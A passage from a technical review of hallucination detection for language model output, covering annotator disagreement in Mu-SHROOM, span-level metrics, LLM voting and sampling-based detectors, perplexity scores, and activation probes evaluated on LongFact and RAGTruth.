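Part of this difference comes from the number of annotators. If each annotator marks a different word of equal length, agreement is 1/3 with three annotators and 1/12 with twelve. Some English responses had twelve annotators, Spanish and Chinese ones had up to six, and most other languages had three. When the organisers drew smaller panels at random from the larger ones, agreement rose, but not enough to explain the whole difference. Working conditions may explain some of the rest. In most languages, the same three people annotated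 every response after a briefing. In English and Chinese, each member of a large pool annotated about 20 responses without a briefing.

### One annotator against the others

Belikova and Rykov re-analysed the English test set, where agreement was lowest. It has 154 responses, each marked by nearly eleven annotators on average, which gives 1,665 sets of spans. In a leave-one-annotator-out design, they scored each annotator's marks against those of the others, as if the marks were a detector's output. They used two references, a majority reference containing the characters that more than half of the others marked, and a union containing those that at least one marked.

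| Metric | Against the majority | Against the union |
|---|---|---|
| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

The exact span F1 of 0.288 means one annotator's spans seldom start and end exactly where the majority's do. Against the union, F1 falls to 0.071 because the union takes the widest boundary anyone chose and joins marks that touch. On this dataset, a detector with a low exact span F1 may be no worse at placing boundaries than a typical annotator.

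### Annotators and systems

The best English system in the competition had an IoU of 0.65, compared with 0.561 for the average annotator. This doesn't show that the system is better at finding hallucinations. Annotators mark what they think is wrong without seeing what anyone else marked, while a developer can tune a system on the validation labels until its spans are about as long as the majority's.

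Suppose five annotators all see that "1899" is the wrong year. Three mark "1899" and two mark "in 1899". If we score each annotator against the characters that more than half of the other four marked, the reference is always "1899". The three get an IoU of 1 and the two get 0.57, for an average of 0.83. A system that always leaves out the preposition gets 1, although it is no better at checking the date than any of the five.

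The two figures also come from slightly different tests. The system is scored against every annotator's votes, while each annotator is scored against only the other annotators' votes. In addition, 0.65 is the best result from 41 teams, while 0.561 is an average over annotators.

*UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* claims "better-than-human accuracy" for its prompted systems. Members of the team annotated the English validation set themselves and averaged an IoU of 0.43 against the official labels. The best of them reached 0.48, and the team's best system reached 0.57. But the team points out that its members did not have the exact reference pages and may have interpreted the task differently from the official annotators. It also found that people's spans varied a good deal even when they agreed on the facts. Automatically tuning the prompt on the competition's labels also raised GPT-4o's score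 from 0.44 to 0.57, though the smaller GPT-4o-mini reached 0.55 without tuning. To find out whether systems beat people, researchers would have to establish which statements are false and count how many each side finds, regardless of where the marked spans begin and end.

### Span Coverage F1

Belikova and Rykov looked at 6,280 pairs of annotators who had marked the same response differently, excluding pairs in which either marked nothing. In 1,403 of these pairs (22.3%), one annotator's marks lay wholly inside the other's and both had the same number of separate spans. These annotators probably agreed on what was wrong and differed only on how much surrounding text to mark.

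In one example from the test set, a model was asked how far back collage goes and answered that the earliest known collages are from "the 5th century BC, in the form of wall paintings in Pompeii". The Wikipedia evidence dates paper collage to 10th-century Japan. *Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) reports that three annotators marked "5th century BC" and one marked only the "5". The reference span runs from the "5" to "Pompeii".

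Span Coverage F1 accepts any mark inside the reference span, so on the collage answer it gives very different results from IoU:

| Prediction | Character IoU | Exact span F1 | Span Coverage F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole reference span | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "5th century BC" | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| "5" | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |
| The whole reference span plus "the" before it | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |

The metric penalizes a mark that is even one character too long, but not one that is too short, no matter by how much. This is why the average annotator's score rises from 0.410 against the majority to 0.750 against the union, while scores on the other metrics fall. The union is wider, so more of each person's marks fit inside it.

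Belikova and Rykov tested the weakness by marking one character inside each reference span. The marks covered 3.1% of the reference characters and scored a Span Coverage F1 of 1.000 but an IoU of 0.031.

The choice of metric can decide which detector looks best. Rykov and colleagues used Span Coverage F1 to evaluate their detector, Enoki. Enoki breaks a response into small facts and marks only the detail that makes a fact unsupported, so its spans tend to be short. On English Mu-SHROOM, the strongest version of Enoki scored 0.52, while the large version of LettuceDetect, a token classifier trained on RAGTruth, scored 0.01. The large LettuceDetect model had a token F1 of 0.46 on the English Mu-SHROOM data in *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), a benchmark that combines six annotated datasets. The detector received different evidence in the two evaluations, so the scores are not strictly comparable,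 but much of the difference probably comes from the metric.

### Disagreement about boundaries and about truth

In the collage answer, the annotators who marked "5" and those who marked "5th century BC" all rejected the date but disagreed about the error's boundaries. The wall paintings in Pompeii raise a separate question of whether the claim is true, or at least whether the evidence supports it. Three annotators also marked the paintings, and the reference combines both problems into one span.

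The annotator share mixes the two kinds of disagreement, but it is possible to separate them. Take a stretch of text in which at least one annotator marked something. For any character in it,

share = (fraction of annotators who marked anything in the stretch) × (fraction of those who included this character).

The share of annotators who marked a word is the fraction who marked any error there, multiplied by the fraction of those who included the word. If all three annotators mark a wrong year and one also marks the preposition before it, the preposition's share is 1 × 1/3. If one annotator marks a phrase and the other two mark nothing, the phrase's share is 1/3 × 1. Both shares are 1/3, but only the second suggests doubt about whether there is an error. The organisers released each annotator's marks, so researchers could compute both factors and score detectors on each. The factors don't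 perfectly separate doubt about an error's existence from disagreement about its boundaries, because adjacent errors can merge into one stretch, and an annotator who marks nothing may have missed the error rather than judged the text correct.

*HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), an Arabic corpus, reports agreement on whether an answer contains an error separately from agreement on where the error is. Experts labelled the answers, and reviewers then verified the labels. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.92 on whether an answer contained an error, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their IoU was 0.83 on the location of the errors. That IoU is far higher than the English Mu-SHROOM figure, but the reviewers seem to have checked existing marks, and people are likely to agree more when they can see each other's marks than when they mark errors independently.

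In image description, disagreement can be much greater. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), an entry in a later competition from the same series, reports that 80–86% of the characters marked as hallucinated, depending on the language, were marked by only one of three annotators. A majority vote would discard all of these. Some of the disagreement was about boundaries, as when an annotator also marked accurate details attached to a misidentified feature. In other cases, an annotator marked general knowledge that was true but hard to verify, so the disagreement was about what counts as evidence.

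Huang and Lane prompted GPT-5-mini to find unsupported text and tried to separate its boundary errors from the hallucinations it missed. The model's marks overlapped 7,542 of the 10,066 reference spans (74.9%). They take this as a sign that many apparent failures are only disagreements about boundaries. Overlap is a lenient test, though, because when the model marked too much, it exceeded the reference span by 23 words on average, enough to include a different claim.

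A stronger model, GPT-5.4, then classified the 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini missed entirely, and it attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human annotators. If that is right, about 16% of all the reference spans mark text that is not a hallucination. But no expert checked the classification, and two models from the same developer may miss the same errors.

### Correcting an answer instead of highlighting it

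If people disagree about boundaries partly because highlighting is a vague task, a more concrete task might reduce the disagreement. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked people to correct answers instead of highlighting the errors in them. Forty participants each corrected 15 of the 150 answers in the Chinese Mu-SHROOM test set, using a word processor that tracked their changes. Half checked facts with Google and half with GPT-4o, and each answer ended up with four corrected versions, two made with each tool. Liu and colleagues counted deleted text as hallucinated and compared it with Mu-SHROOM's original highlights.

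The table gives the average number of tokens per answer that count as hallucinated, depending on how many annotators have to agree.

| Annotators who must agree | Highlighting | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 195 | 269 |
| 75% | 87 | 226 |
| All | 30 | 157 |

Liu and colleagues also calculated how often two annotators treated a token the same way. The average was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for highlighting. Elsewhere they give 79.61% for rewriting, without explaining the difference. They conclude that rewriting finds more hallucinations and produces more consistent labels.

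The average agreement of 0.462 for highlighting is suspiciously low. Two people who each mark tokens at random with probability *p* agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below 0.5. The average could fall below that if some annotators marked most of an answer and others marked little, or if the calculation left out tokens that nobody marked, on which everyone agrees. In the second case, the comparison with rewriting would be unfair.

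The experiment also differed from Mu-SHROOM in its participants, reference tools and instructions. Some Chinese answers had six annotators highlighting them, and six people are less likely to be unanimous than four. Liu and colleagues did not correct for chance, so agreement can rise just because everyone deletes most of the answer.

People who rewrite an answer may also mark different text than people who highlight its errors. In one example, a model gave *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added that it won the Palme d'Or. A participant replaced the title and deleted the sentence about the prize. The film did win the Palme d'Or, so someone highlighting false statements might reasonably leave that sentence unmarked, but it no longer fit once the title changed. Rewriting may well reduce disagreement about boundaries, since people have to produce a sentence that works.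 Measuring any reduction would require randomly assigning similar people to the two tasks, with the same tools.

### Three votes are a small sample

Whichever task annotators do, the share is an estimate from a few people. Suppose 40% of all suitable annotators would mark a certain character, so that a majority would leave it unmarked. The chance that at least two out of three randomly chosen annotators mark it is

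3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

The recorded share of annotators who marked the character would be 0 in 22% of three-person panels, 1/3 in 43%, 2/3 in 29% and 1 in 6%. The binary label would therefore be "hallucinated" 35% of the time, even though most people think the character is not hallucinated. Two separate panels would give it different binary labels 46% of the time.

Larger panels reduce these errors, but slowly. With twelve annotators, the chance of a "hallucinated" label falls to 16%, and the standard error of the share falls from 0.28 to 0.14. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 96 annotators. The errors also don't average out over the characters of a phrase, because annotators mark whole phrases, so one person's decision changes the share for every character in it.

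This calculation assumes a new random panel for each response. In most Mu-SHROOM languages, the same three people annotated both the validation and the test responses, so their habits affect both sets. If one of the three always includes the preposition before a wrong date, every such preposition has a share of at least 1/3. A detector tuned on the validation set could learn this habit and so get a higher correlation on the test set without getting better at predicting what other readers would mark.

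## Scores built from votes, repeated samples and word probabilities

Many Mu-SHROOM teams scored each word without a trained token classifier. Some imitated the annotators by having several language models mark the same response. Others checked whether a model gave the same answer each time it was sampled, or measured the probability that language models assigned to each word. All three methods produce scores that look like probabilities of error, but none measures that probability directly.

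### Votes among language models

*MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi, 2025) used four models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen 2.5 Max, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. One model reads the question and answer and lists the phrases it judges to be hallucinated. Each of the other three gives every listed phrase a probability, and the phrase's score is the average of the three. The system marks phrases that score at least 0.7. On the validation data, a cut-off of 0.5 marked too much and one of 0.8 missed subtle errors.

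Three voters who could only answer yes or no would allow four scores: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A cut-off of 0.7 would then mark a phrase only if all three voted yes, since two out of three is 0.67. Averaging stated probabilities gives finer scores. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 average 0.73, which is enough to mark the phrase, while 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 average 0.67, which is not. Coarse scores do little harm in Mu-SHROOM itself, because the reference shares in most languages take the same four values. They matter more to someone who reads the scores as probabilities and wants to tell a 75% chance of error from a 95% chance.

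The average estimates how confident the three voters are that a phrase is wrong. Every character in the phrase gets the same score, so the scores can't reflect disagreement about where the error starts and ends. Text that the first model doesn't list gets 0, even if all three voters would have rejected it. The choice of first model therefore matters a good deal. In Italian, the IoU was 0.48 with Qwen proposing the phrases and 0.74 with GPT-4o, and the correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.76. (Changing the first model also changes which three models vote.)

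Liu and Chen (2025), in *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, had each voter mark the text independently. For each response, a language model suggests roles, as different as possible, for people who could check the answer. DeepSeek-V3 (GPT-4o for German and French) then marks the response 12 times, each time in a different role. In each run, the model writes its own answer to the question, compares the response with that answer and with a summary of a Wikipedia page, and copies out the response with double angle brackets around the errors. A token's score is the fraction of the 12 runs that marked it, so there are 13 possible values. Copying the text avoids asking the model for character positions, which language models count badly. With a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, marking errors in the copied text raised the English IoU from 0.34 to 0.40.

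This score estimates how likely DeepSeek-V3 is to mark the token when it gets a new role. Twelve runs estimate that quite well, but they are not 12 independent readers, since they share one model and one Wikipedia summary. If the votes of any two runs on a token have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* runs carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 12 runs and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. Liu and Chen don't report the correlation between runs, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

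They report that their system ranked better on correlation than on IoU, and they attribute this to its imitation of a crowd. Their evidence is a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank) of 0.34 for correlation and 0.26 for IoU. This difference is weak support for the claim because first places dominate the average, and with 14 languages, one more first place would account for most of the difference.

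Mitrović, Cornelius and colleagues (2025), in *Swushroomsia at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, combined different models with different prompts. Six models and three prompts gave 18 artificial annotators. One prompt was brief, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one told the model to mark anything with the slightest chance of being wrong. The system cuts the response at every point where any annotator's mark starts or ends, and gives each piece the score

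*P* = number of annotators that marked the piece / number of annotators.

Scoring each part of the text by the share of annotators who marked it preserves disagreement about where a span starts and ends, which averaging over whole phrases loses. If all 18 annotators mark "1899" and six also mark the "in" before it, "1899" gets 1 and "in" gets 0.33.

Merging gave the best correlation in all ten languages the team tested. In English, it reached 0.65, the highest of any team. But a single model with a single prompt had the best IoU in seven of the ten languages. Part of merging's advantage on correlation arises because a single run gives only binary marks. The single runs' advantage on IoU may also be smaller than it looks, because the best result came from 18 single runs but only three merged versions, one with all the annotators and two without the weakest.

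The share also depends on how the team put the panel together. If each model marks a doubtful date only under the sensitive prompt, the date's score is 6/18, or 0.33. Adding a second sensitive prompt with the same effect would raise the score to 12/24, or 0.5, even though no model's assessment of the date had changed. Copying errors also lower the score, because the system discards any marked span that does not exactly match the original text, which has the same effect as a vote that the text is clean.

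### Repeating the check

SelfCheckGPT (2023) asks a model the same question several times and tests whether the new answers support the original one. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hong, Markchom and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method by repeating the check instead of the answer. The system searches Wikipedia or Google for the keywords in the question and gives the results to a GPT model along with the response. The model lists the hallucinated words, and the system repeats this step five times. It then merges listed spans that overlap or touch into one interval and scores each interval.

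There are two formulas, one for each of two prompts. The first prompt asks only for a list of unsupported words. The score is the average fraction of the interval that each run marked:

*p* = (1/*n*) Σ (*o*ₖ / *L*),

where *n* is the number of runs, *o*ₖ is the number of characters in the interval that run *k* marked, and *L* is the interval's length. The second prompt also asks for a probability, *p*ₖ, and the system averages these probabilities, weighted by the number of marked characters, and raises the result to the power 1.2:

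*p* = (Σ *o*ₖ*p*ₖ / Σ *o*ₖ)^1.2.

In this second formula, a run that marks nothing has an *o*ₖ of 0 and drops out of both sums. If one run of five marks a year with a probability of 0.9 and the other four do not mark it, the score is 0.9^1.2, or 0.88, the same as if all five runs had marked it with that probability. The first formula would give 0.2 in the first case and 1 in the second. The second formula therefore does not capture the disagreement between runs that repeating them was supposed to reveal.

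The exponent of 1.2 applies only to the average, regardless of how many runs produced it, and lowers any value between 0 and 1. Hong and colleagues nonetheless say that it gives more weight to intervals that several runs marked. The exponent keeps the scores in the same order, so the Spearman correlation doesn't change. Its only effect on IoU is that the 0.5 cut-off corresponds to 0.56 on the original average.

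The probabilities mix certainty with severity. Hong and colleagues tell the model to use values above 0.7 for severe factual errors, 0.5 to 0.7 for unverifiable content, and 0.1 to 0.3 for minor inaccuracies. A minor inaccuracy would therefore get a low score even if the model were fully confident that it was an error.

Joining the marks also removes information about boundaries. Suppose four runs mark "1899" and the fifth marks "in 1899" in the sentence "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 and stands in Paris". The table compares voting on separate pieces with the two interval formulas, with every stated probability set to 0.9.

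| Method | Score of "in" | Score of "1899" | IoU if the reference is "1899" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on separate pieces | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Joined interval, average fraction marked | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Joined interval, stated probabilities | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.57 |

One run's wider mark is enough to extend the span for all five.

### Comparing repeated answers

*keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* stays closer to the original SelfCheckGPT. It asks Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to answer the question 20 times. It then cuts the response under test into short overlapping windows and looks for similar passages in the 20 answers. The window's score is

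0.4 × semantic entropy + 0.4 × lexical entropy + 0.2 × (1 − matches / 20).

Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. The lexical entropy is higher when the matching passages use different wordings. To compute the semantic entropy, the method compares the meaning of each matching passage with that of the window, turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1, and takes their entropy. Windows that score above a cut-off, between 0.5 and 0.7 depending on the language, become spans. The method merges overlapping spans and averages their scores, weighted by length.

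The idea is that a model gives the same answer each time if it has learned a fact and different answers if it hasn't. The printed formula does not fit this idea, because the semantic entropy is log *m* when *m* passages match a window equally well, so it grows as more answers agree. A phrase that appears word for word in all 20 answers scores 0.4 × log 20, or about 1.2, and gets marked, while a phrase that appears in none of them scores 0.2 and goes unmarked. The system's scores correlated positively with the annotator shares in all 14 languages, so the program that produced the scores probably differs from the formula.

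A second problem is the sampling temperature of 0.1. Sampling at temperature *T* raises the odds between any two next tokens to the power 1/*T*. If the model gives one year twice the probability of another, the odds at a temperature of 0.1 are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. Twenty answers would almost certainly all give the first year, so they would not reveal the model's considerable uncertainty.

Llama-3.2-3B also did not generate most of the responses it was checking. The score therefore estimates how far a response departs from what this small model would generate, not the uncertainty of the model that produced the response. *UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich) compared responses with samples from a stronger model and with samples from the original one. Both methods did better than marking all the text as hallucinated.

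### The probability of each word

A language model assigns a probability to every token in a text. The less probable the token, the higher its perplexity. High perplexity can indicate an error, but uncommon words also have high perplexity, even when they are true.

*Ask a Local* tries to separate the two cases by comparing models that specialise in different languages. Its example is the false statement that Philip II was the last Habsburg king of Spain. Most models give this a low perplexity, but one trained on Spanish text should give it a higher one, because the last was Charles II. The correct name, "Charles", has a higher perplexity in general, but its perplexity isn't especially high under the Spanish model.

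The method works in five steps.

1. Each specialised model calculates a perplexity for every token, and the highest value among a word's tokens becomes the word's perplexity.
2. The method rescales each model's values so that the words of the question have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which makes the models comparable.
3. Llama-3.1-8B judges which specialities suit the question, and its answer gives each model a weight.
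4. The "local" perplexity is the average using these weights, and the "foreign" perplexity is an average that favours the other models.
5. The word's score is *β* × (divergence between local and foreign) + (1 − *β*) × (perplexity over all models), with *β* at about 0.5.

The paper writes the divergence as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between probability distributions, but applies it to two single numbers that can be negative after rescaling. It is better understood as the gap between those numbers. The whole score estimates how unexpected a word is and gives extra weight to words that are unexpected mainly to the relevant specialist. The score isn't on a probability scale, so 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of error.

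The method builds spans by first selecting the words that score more than 0.016 standard deviations above the response's own average. Llama-3.1-8B then expands each selected word into a complete phrase, which takes on the word's score. Since some words in any response score above average, the method marks something even in an error-free response. This did little harm in Mu-SHROOM, where only five of the 154 English test responses had no errors, but it would produce constant false alarms on mostly accurate text.

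### How averaging hides a short doubtful stretch

Many detectors average word probabilities over the whole response, which can hide a short error. Suppose a response has 100 words of one token each. The model gave 98 of them a probability of 0.95 and the two words of a wrong name a probability of 0.1. The geometric mean, on which perplexity is based, is 0.91. A correct response in which every word has a probability of 0.90 scores 0.90, so it looks slightly more suspicious than the response with the wrong name.

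Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, use the least confident pair of neighbouring words instead. If *q*ₖ is the average probability of the tokens in word *k*, the risk score of the response is

*R* = −log( minₖ (*q*ₖ + *q*ₖ₊₁) / 2 ).

In the example, the response with the wrong name has a risk of 2.30 and the correct one has a risk of 0.11. Using two words instead of one makes the score less sensitive to a single rare but correct word.

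The method produces one score for each response. In a question-answering test with four models and four datasets, its average AUROC was 0.15 or 0.18 higher than perplexity's, depending on the criterion for a correct answer. On RAGTruth's human labels, its AUROC was 0.59, while perplexity's was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. One RAGTruth response included the claim that France "opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War", which its sources did not support. The pair "opposed Indian" placed this response at the 99.9th percentile of risk, while perplexity placed it at the 39.5th.

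The least confident pair of words is a poor span detector. On the 411 RAGTruth responses with hallucinations, it overlapped a human-marked span only 14% of the time. Using the least confident sentence instead of the pair raised the AUROC on RAGTruth to 0.67, but lowered it on all four question-answering datasets.

### Results on Mu-SHROOM

The table gives the English and Italian test results for the six Mu-SHROOM systems described in detail above. For Hong and colleagues, it shows the version with GPT-4o and full Google results. For Mitrović and colleagues, it shows the best IoU and the best correlation, which come from different versions of the system.

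| System | Source of the score | English IoU | English correlation | Italian IoU | Italian correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hikal and colleagues | Three models' stated probabilities | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Liu and Chen | Share of 12 runs | 0.54 | not reported | 0.71 | not reported |
| Mitrović and colleagues | Share of up to 18 model and prompt pairs | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
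| Hong and colleagues | Five repeated checks | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *keepitsimple* | Disagreement among 20 answers | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| *Ask a Local* | Word perplexities | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Mark every character | None | 0.35 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |

On the English validation set, Liu and Chen's system had a correlation of 0.56 when it used DeepSeek-V3 and 0.63 when it used GPT-4o, although its IoU was slightly lower with GPT-4o.

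The last two systems, *keepitsimple* and *Ask a Local*, did much worse than the other four. Marking every character as hallucinated gave a higher IoU than *keepitsimple* in three of the 14 languages and a higher one than *Ask a Local* in ten. Both systems still had positive correlations in every language, so their scores contain some information about where the errors are.

These results don't show that voting produces better scores than measuring uncertainty. The four stronger systems used large commercial or open models, and two of them also retrieved text from the web, while the two weaker ones used much smaller models without any sources. A stronger model alone can make a large difference. Hong and colleagues list the same keyword method, source and number of repeats for two versions that use different models. In English, the GPT-3.5 version had an IoU of 0.37 and a correlation of 0.39,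 while the GPT-4o version had 0.48 and 0.53.

### Confident repetition

The main weakness of these methods is that a model can repeat the same false statement with confidence. If a model gives a particular wrong year 97% of the time, 20 independent answers will all contain that year 54% of the time. More samples would only make the estimate of that 97% more precise. Agreement between samples shows how consistently the model gives an answer, and a model can repeat a misconception that is widespread in its training data as consistently as it repeats a fact.

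Word probabilities have the same weakness. In another RAGTruth response, a model gave instructions that were not in its sources for baking hard-boiled eggs in the oven. Perplexity and the least confident word pair both put this response at the first percentile of risk, among the safest in the set. Qiao and colleagues also tested confident hallucinations more broadly, defining them as hallucinated responses whose average uncertainty was no higher than that of a typical correct response. At cut-offs allowing 10% false alarms, their method caught 9% of the confident hallucinations and 15% of the others. Perplexity caught none of the confident ones and 8% of the others.

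Voting helps only if the runs or models make different mistakes. Twelve runs of one model will usually repeat the same false claims, and models from different companies may share some of them because they are trained on much of the same public text. Hikal and colleagues' system ranked first in Arabic and Basque without looking anything up, but its four models were probably stronger than many of those that wrote the responses. That advantage disappears when the text to be checked comes from an equally strong model.

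Evidence from outside the models is a more direct remedy. Hong and colleagues added web search to SelfCheckGPT because comparing a model's answers can fail when the model hallucinates consistently. The retrieved text can also be wrong, as they acknowledge, and then all five repeated checks are likely to make the same mistake. A detector trained on averaged model judgements would have the same problem, because its labels would include the errors that the models share.

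## Probes trained on binary labels: entity detection and CORTEX

A probe uses a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes for each token before it predicts the next one. Methods that sample the model or look up its word probabilities use only its output. Developers usually train a probe on tokens with yes-or-no labels, but the probe outputs a number between 0 and 1.

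A probe learns its scores by minimizing a training loss, usually cross-entropy, which is −log *p* for a hallucinated token with score *p* and −log(1 − *p*) for a clean one. If the probe cannot distinguish between the tokens in a group, it has to give them all the same score. When 70% of those tokens are labelled hallucinated, the average loss is lowest at a score of 0.7. A probe can therefore learn real frequencies from binary labels, as long as nothing else in the training or later processing shifts the scores.

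### Labelling entities

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) wanted a detector that works while a model is still writing. They chose to detect entities, such as names, dates, places, quantities and citations, because these occupy definite tokens. A claim often isn't complete until the end of the sentence, and checking each one with a search engine is too slow for real-time use.

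The training data came from 2,280 fact-seeking prompts in an existing set, LongFact, and about ten times as many new prompts. Several language models wrote long answers to them. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then picked out the entities in each answer and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The last two labels both count as hallucinated, so a positive label means that Claude could not confirm the entity, not necessarily that the entity is false.

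Half of the marked entities are at most five tokens long. Some are whole clauses, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", which may be false even though the academy exists.

A human annotator who independently checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. The team also inserted 904 errors into rephrased Wikipedia text. Claude caught 80.6% of these errors and missed the rest because it never identified them as entities. It also flagged 15.8% of the entities in the unaltered text. A probe that matched the labels perfectly would give true entities in similar unaltered text an average score of about 0.16.

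### A loss on the highest token score

The simplest probe is a linear head. It multiplies each activation of a token by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

*p*ᵢ = σ(*w* · *h*ᵢ + *b*),

where *h*ᵢ is the list of activations for token *i*, taken from a layer about 95% of the way through the model, and σ is the logistic function. The head leaves the language model unchanged and adds almost no computing time.

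A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, small additions to the model's layers that change the activations to make hallucinations easier to detect. The adapters also change what the model writes. In Llama-3.1-8B, adapters trained without a penalty for changing the model's outputs cut accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 70.9% to 63.4%. With a penalty for departing from the original model's word probabilities, accuracy was 71.2%, and the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890.

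An entity label often covers tokens that aren't wrong. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is, and a probe that learned to score all the tokens highly would also learn to flag "born". The loss therefore has two parts:

(1 − *ω*) × Σ *a*ᵢ CE(label of token *i*, *p*ᵢ) + *ω* × Σ CE(label of entity, highest *p*ᵢ in the entity).

CE is the cross-entropy, the first sum runs over all tokens, and the second runs over the marked entities. The weight *a*ᵢ is 10 for tokens inside an entity, whether supported or hallucinated, and 1 elsewhere. During training, *ω* rises from 0 to 1, so the probe gets feedback on every token at first, but only the second sum contributes to the loss by the end. That sum is low when at least one token in each hallucinated entity scores high and every token in each supported entity scores low. The evaluation also scores each entity by its highest token score.

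### Results and transfer

Obeso and colleagues compared the probes with measures of the model's uncertainty. For semantic entropy in long answers, they sampled ten continuations from just before the entity, grouped them by meaning, and measured how evenly the continuations were spread across the groups. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. HealthBench contains medical questions, TriviaQA contains short trivia questions, and MATH contains mathematics problems.

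| Method | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.706 | 0.645 | 0.812 | 0.780 |
| Entropy of the next token | 0.712 | 0.647 | 0.842 | 0.689 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.604 | 0.810 | 0.793 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.948 | 0.864 |
| LoRA probe | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.983 | 0.875 |

At a false positive rate of 10%, the LoRA probe found 72% of the hallucinated entities in LongFact, while semantic entropy found 39%. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe scored lower than next-token entropy on TriviaQA (0.918 against 0.938) and lower than semantic entropy on MATH (0.845 against 0.852). The LoRA probe scored higher than both entropy measures.

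These tests are easier than highlighting errors in ordinary text. The long-form tests count only the entities that Claude had picked out, so false alarms on other words don't affect the results. The TriviaQA test includes only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five, which removes the doubtful cases where a graded score would be most useful.

The probes transferred well between models. A probe's AUROC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text. All the probes did better on text from smaller models, perhaps because a small model can't recognise some of the true facts in a larger one's text. The MATH results are also a form of transfer, since neither the training data nor the labels included mathematics.

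Probes transferred less well from short answers to long ones than from long to short. Probes trained only on TriviaQA stayed about 0.10 behind on LongFact, no matter how many examples they were trained on, while probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on TriviaQA.

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear head with a small neural network and the maximum with a weighted average that favours high-scoring tokens. They report that AUROC on LongFact rose from 0.902 to 0.953, but their results table gives the same figures for accuracy, to four decimals, so one column may be a copy of the other. Recall at a 10% false positive rate rose only from 0.689 to 0.702, which would be surprising if AUROC had improved that much.

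### Withholding answers by score

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop a model from answering. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the system withheld an answer as soon as any token scored above 0.5. The first four columns below come from their results, with accuracy converted to error rates. The last column follows from the other four, assuming the probe affected only which answers the system withheld.

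| Model | Answered without probe | Answered with probe | Wrong without probe | Wrong with probe | Wrong among withheld answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.1% | 19.1% | 72.1% | 49.6% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1% | 2.2% | 80.3% | 51.2% | 88% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 29.5% | 7.6% | 81.4% | 62.4% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.8% | 9.2% | 90.9% | 76.8% | 93% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.4% | 11.2% | 94.5% | 88.7% | 95% |

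For Llama-3.3-70B, wrong answers fell from 55% of all questions to under 10%, but correct answers also fell, from 21% to just under 10%. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss of correct answers too large for practical use.

The table also gives a rough check of calibration, though the team did not use it that way. No token scored above 0.5 in any answer that was not withheld, so if the scores were calibrated probabilities of error, at most about half of those answers should have been wrong. Half were wrong for Llama-3.3-70B, but 89% were wrong for Qwen-2.5-7B, so the probe's scores on Qwen's answers were too low by at least 0.39 on average. Labels that flag too many true entities can't explain this, because they would push scores up. The scores were probably too low because SimpleQA is much harder for these models than the training prompts, and a probe's scores partly reflect how common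 errors were in its training data. The scores were still somewhat informative, since withheld answers were wrong more often than the others for all five models.

### RAGTruth

CORTEX targets a different kind of error, content that the supplied documents don't support. Its main test is *RAGTruth* (2024), a corpus of responses that language models wrote from source texts, in which annotators marked the unsupported words by hand. The hallucinations occurred naturally.

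*LUMINA* (2025) reports that the dataset has 15,090 training responses and 2,700 test responses, written by six models. The models summarised documents, answered questions from retrieved passages, or turned structured data into prose. Error rates differ greatly between the models. In the question-answering part, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports hallucinations in 4.4% of GPT-4's responses and 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's.

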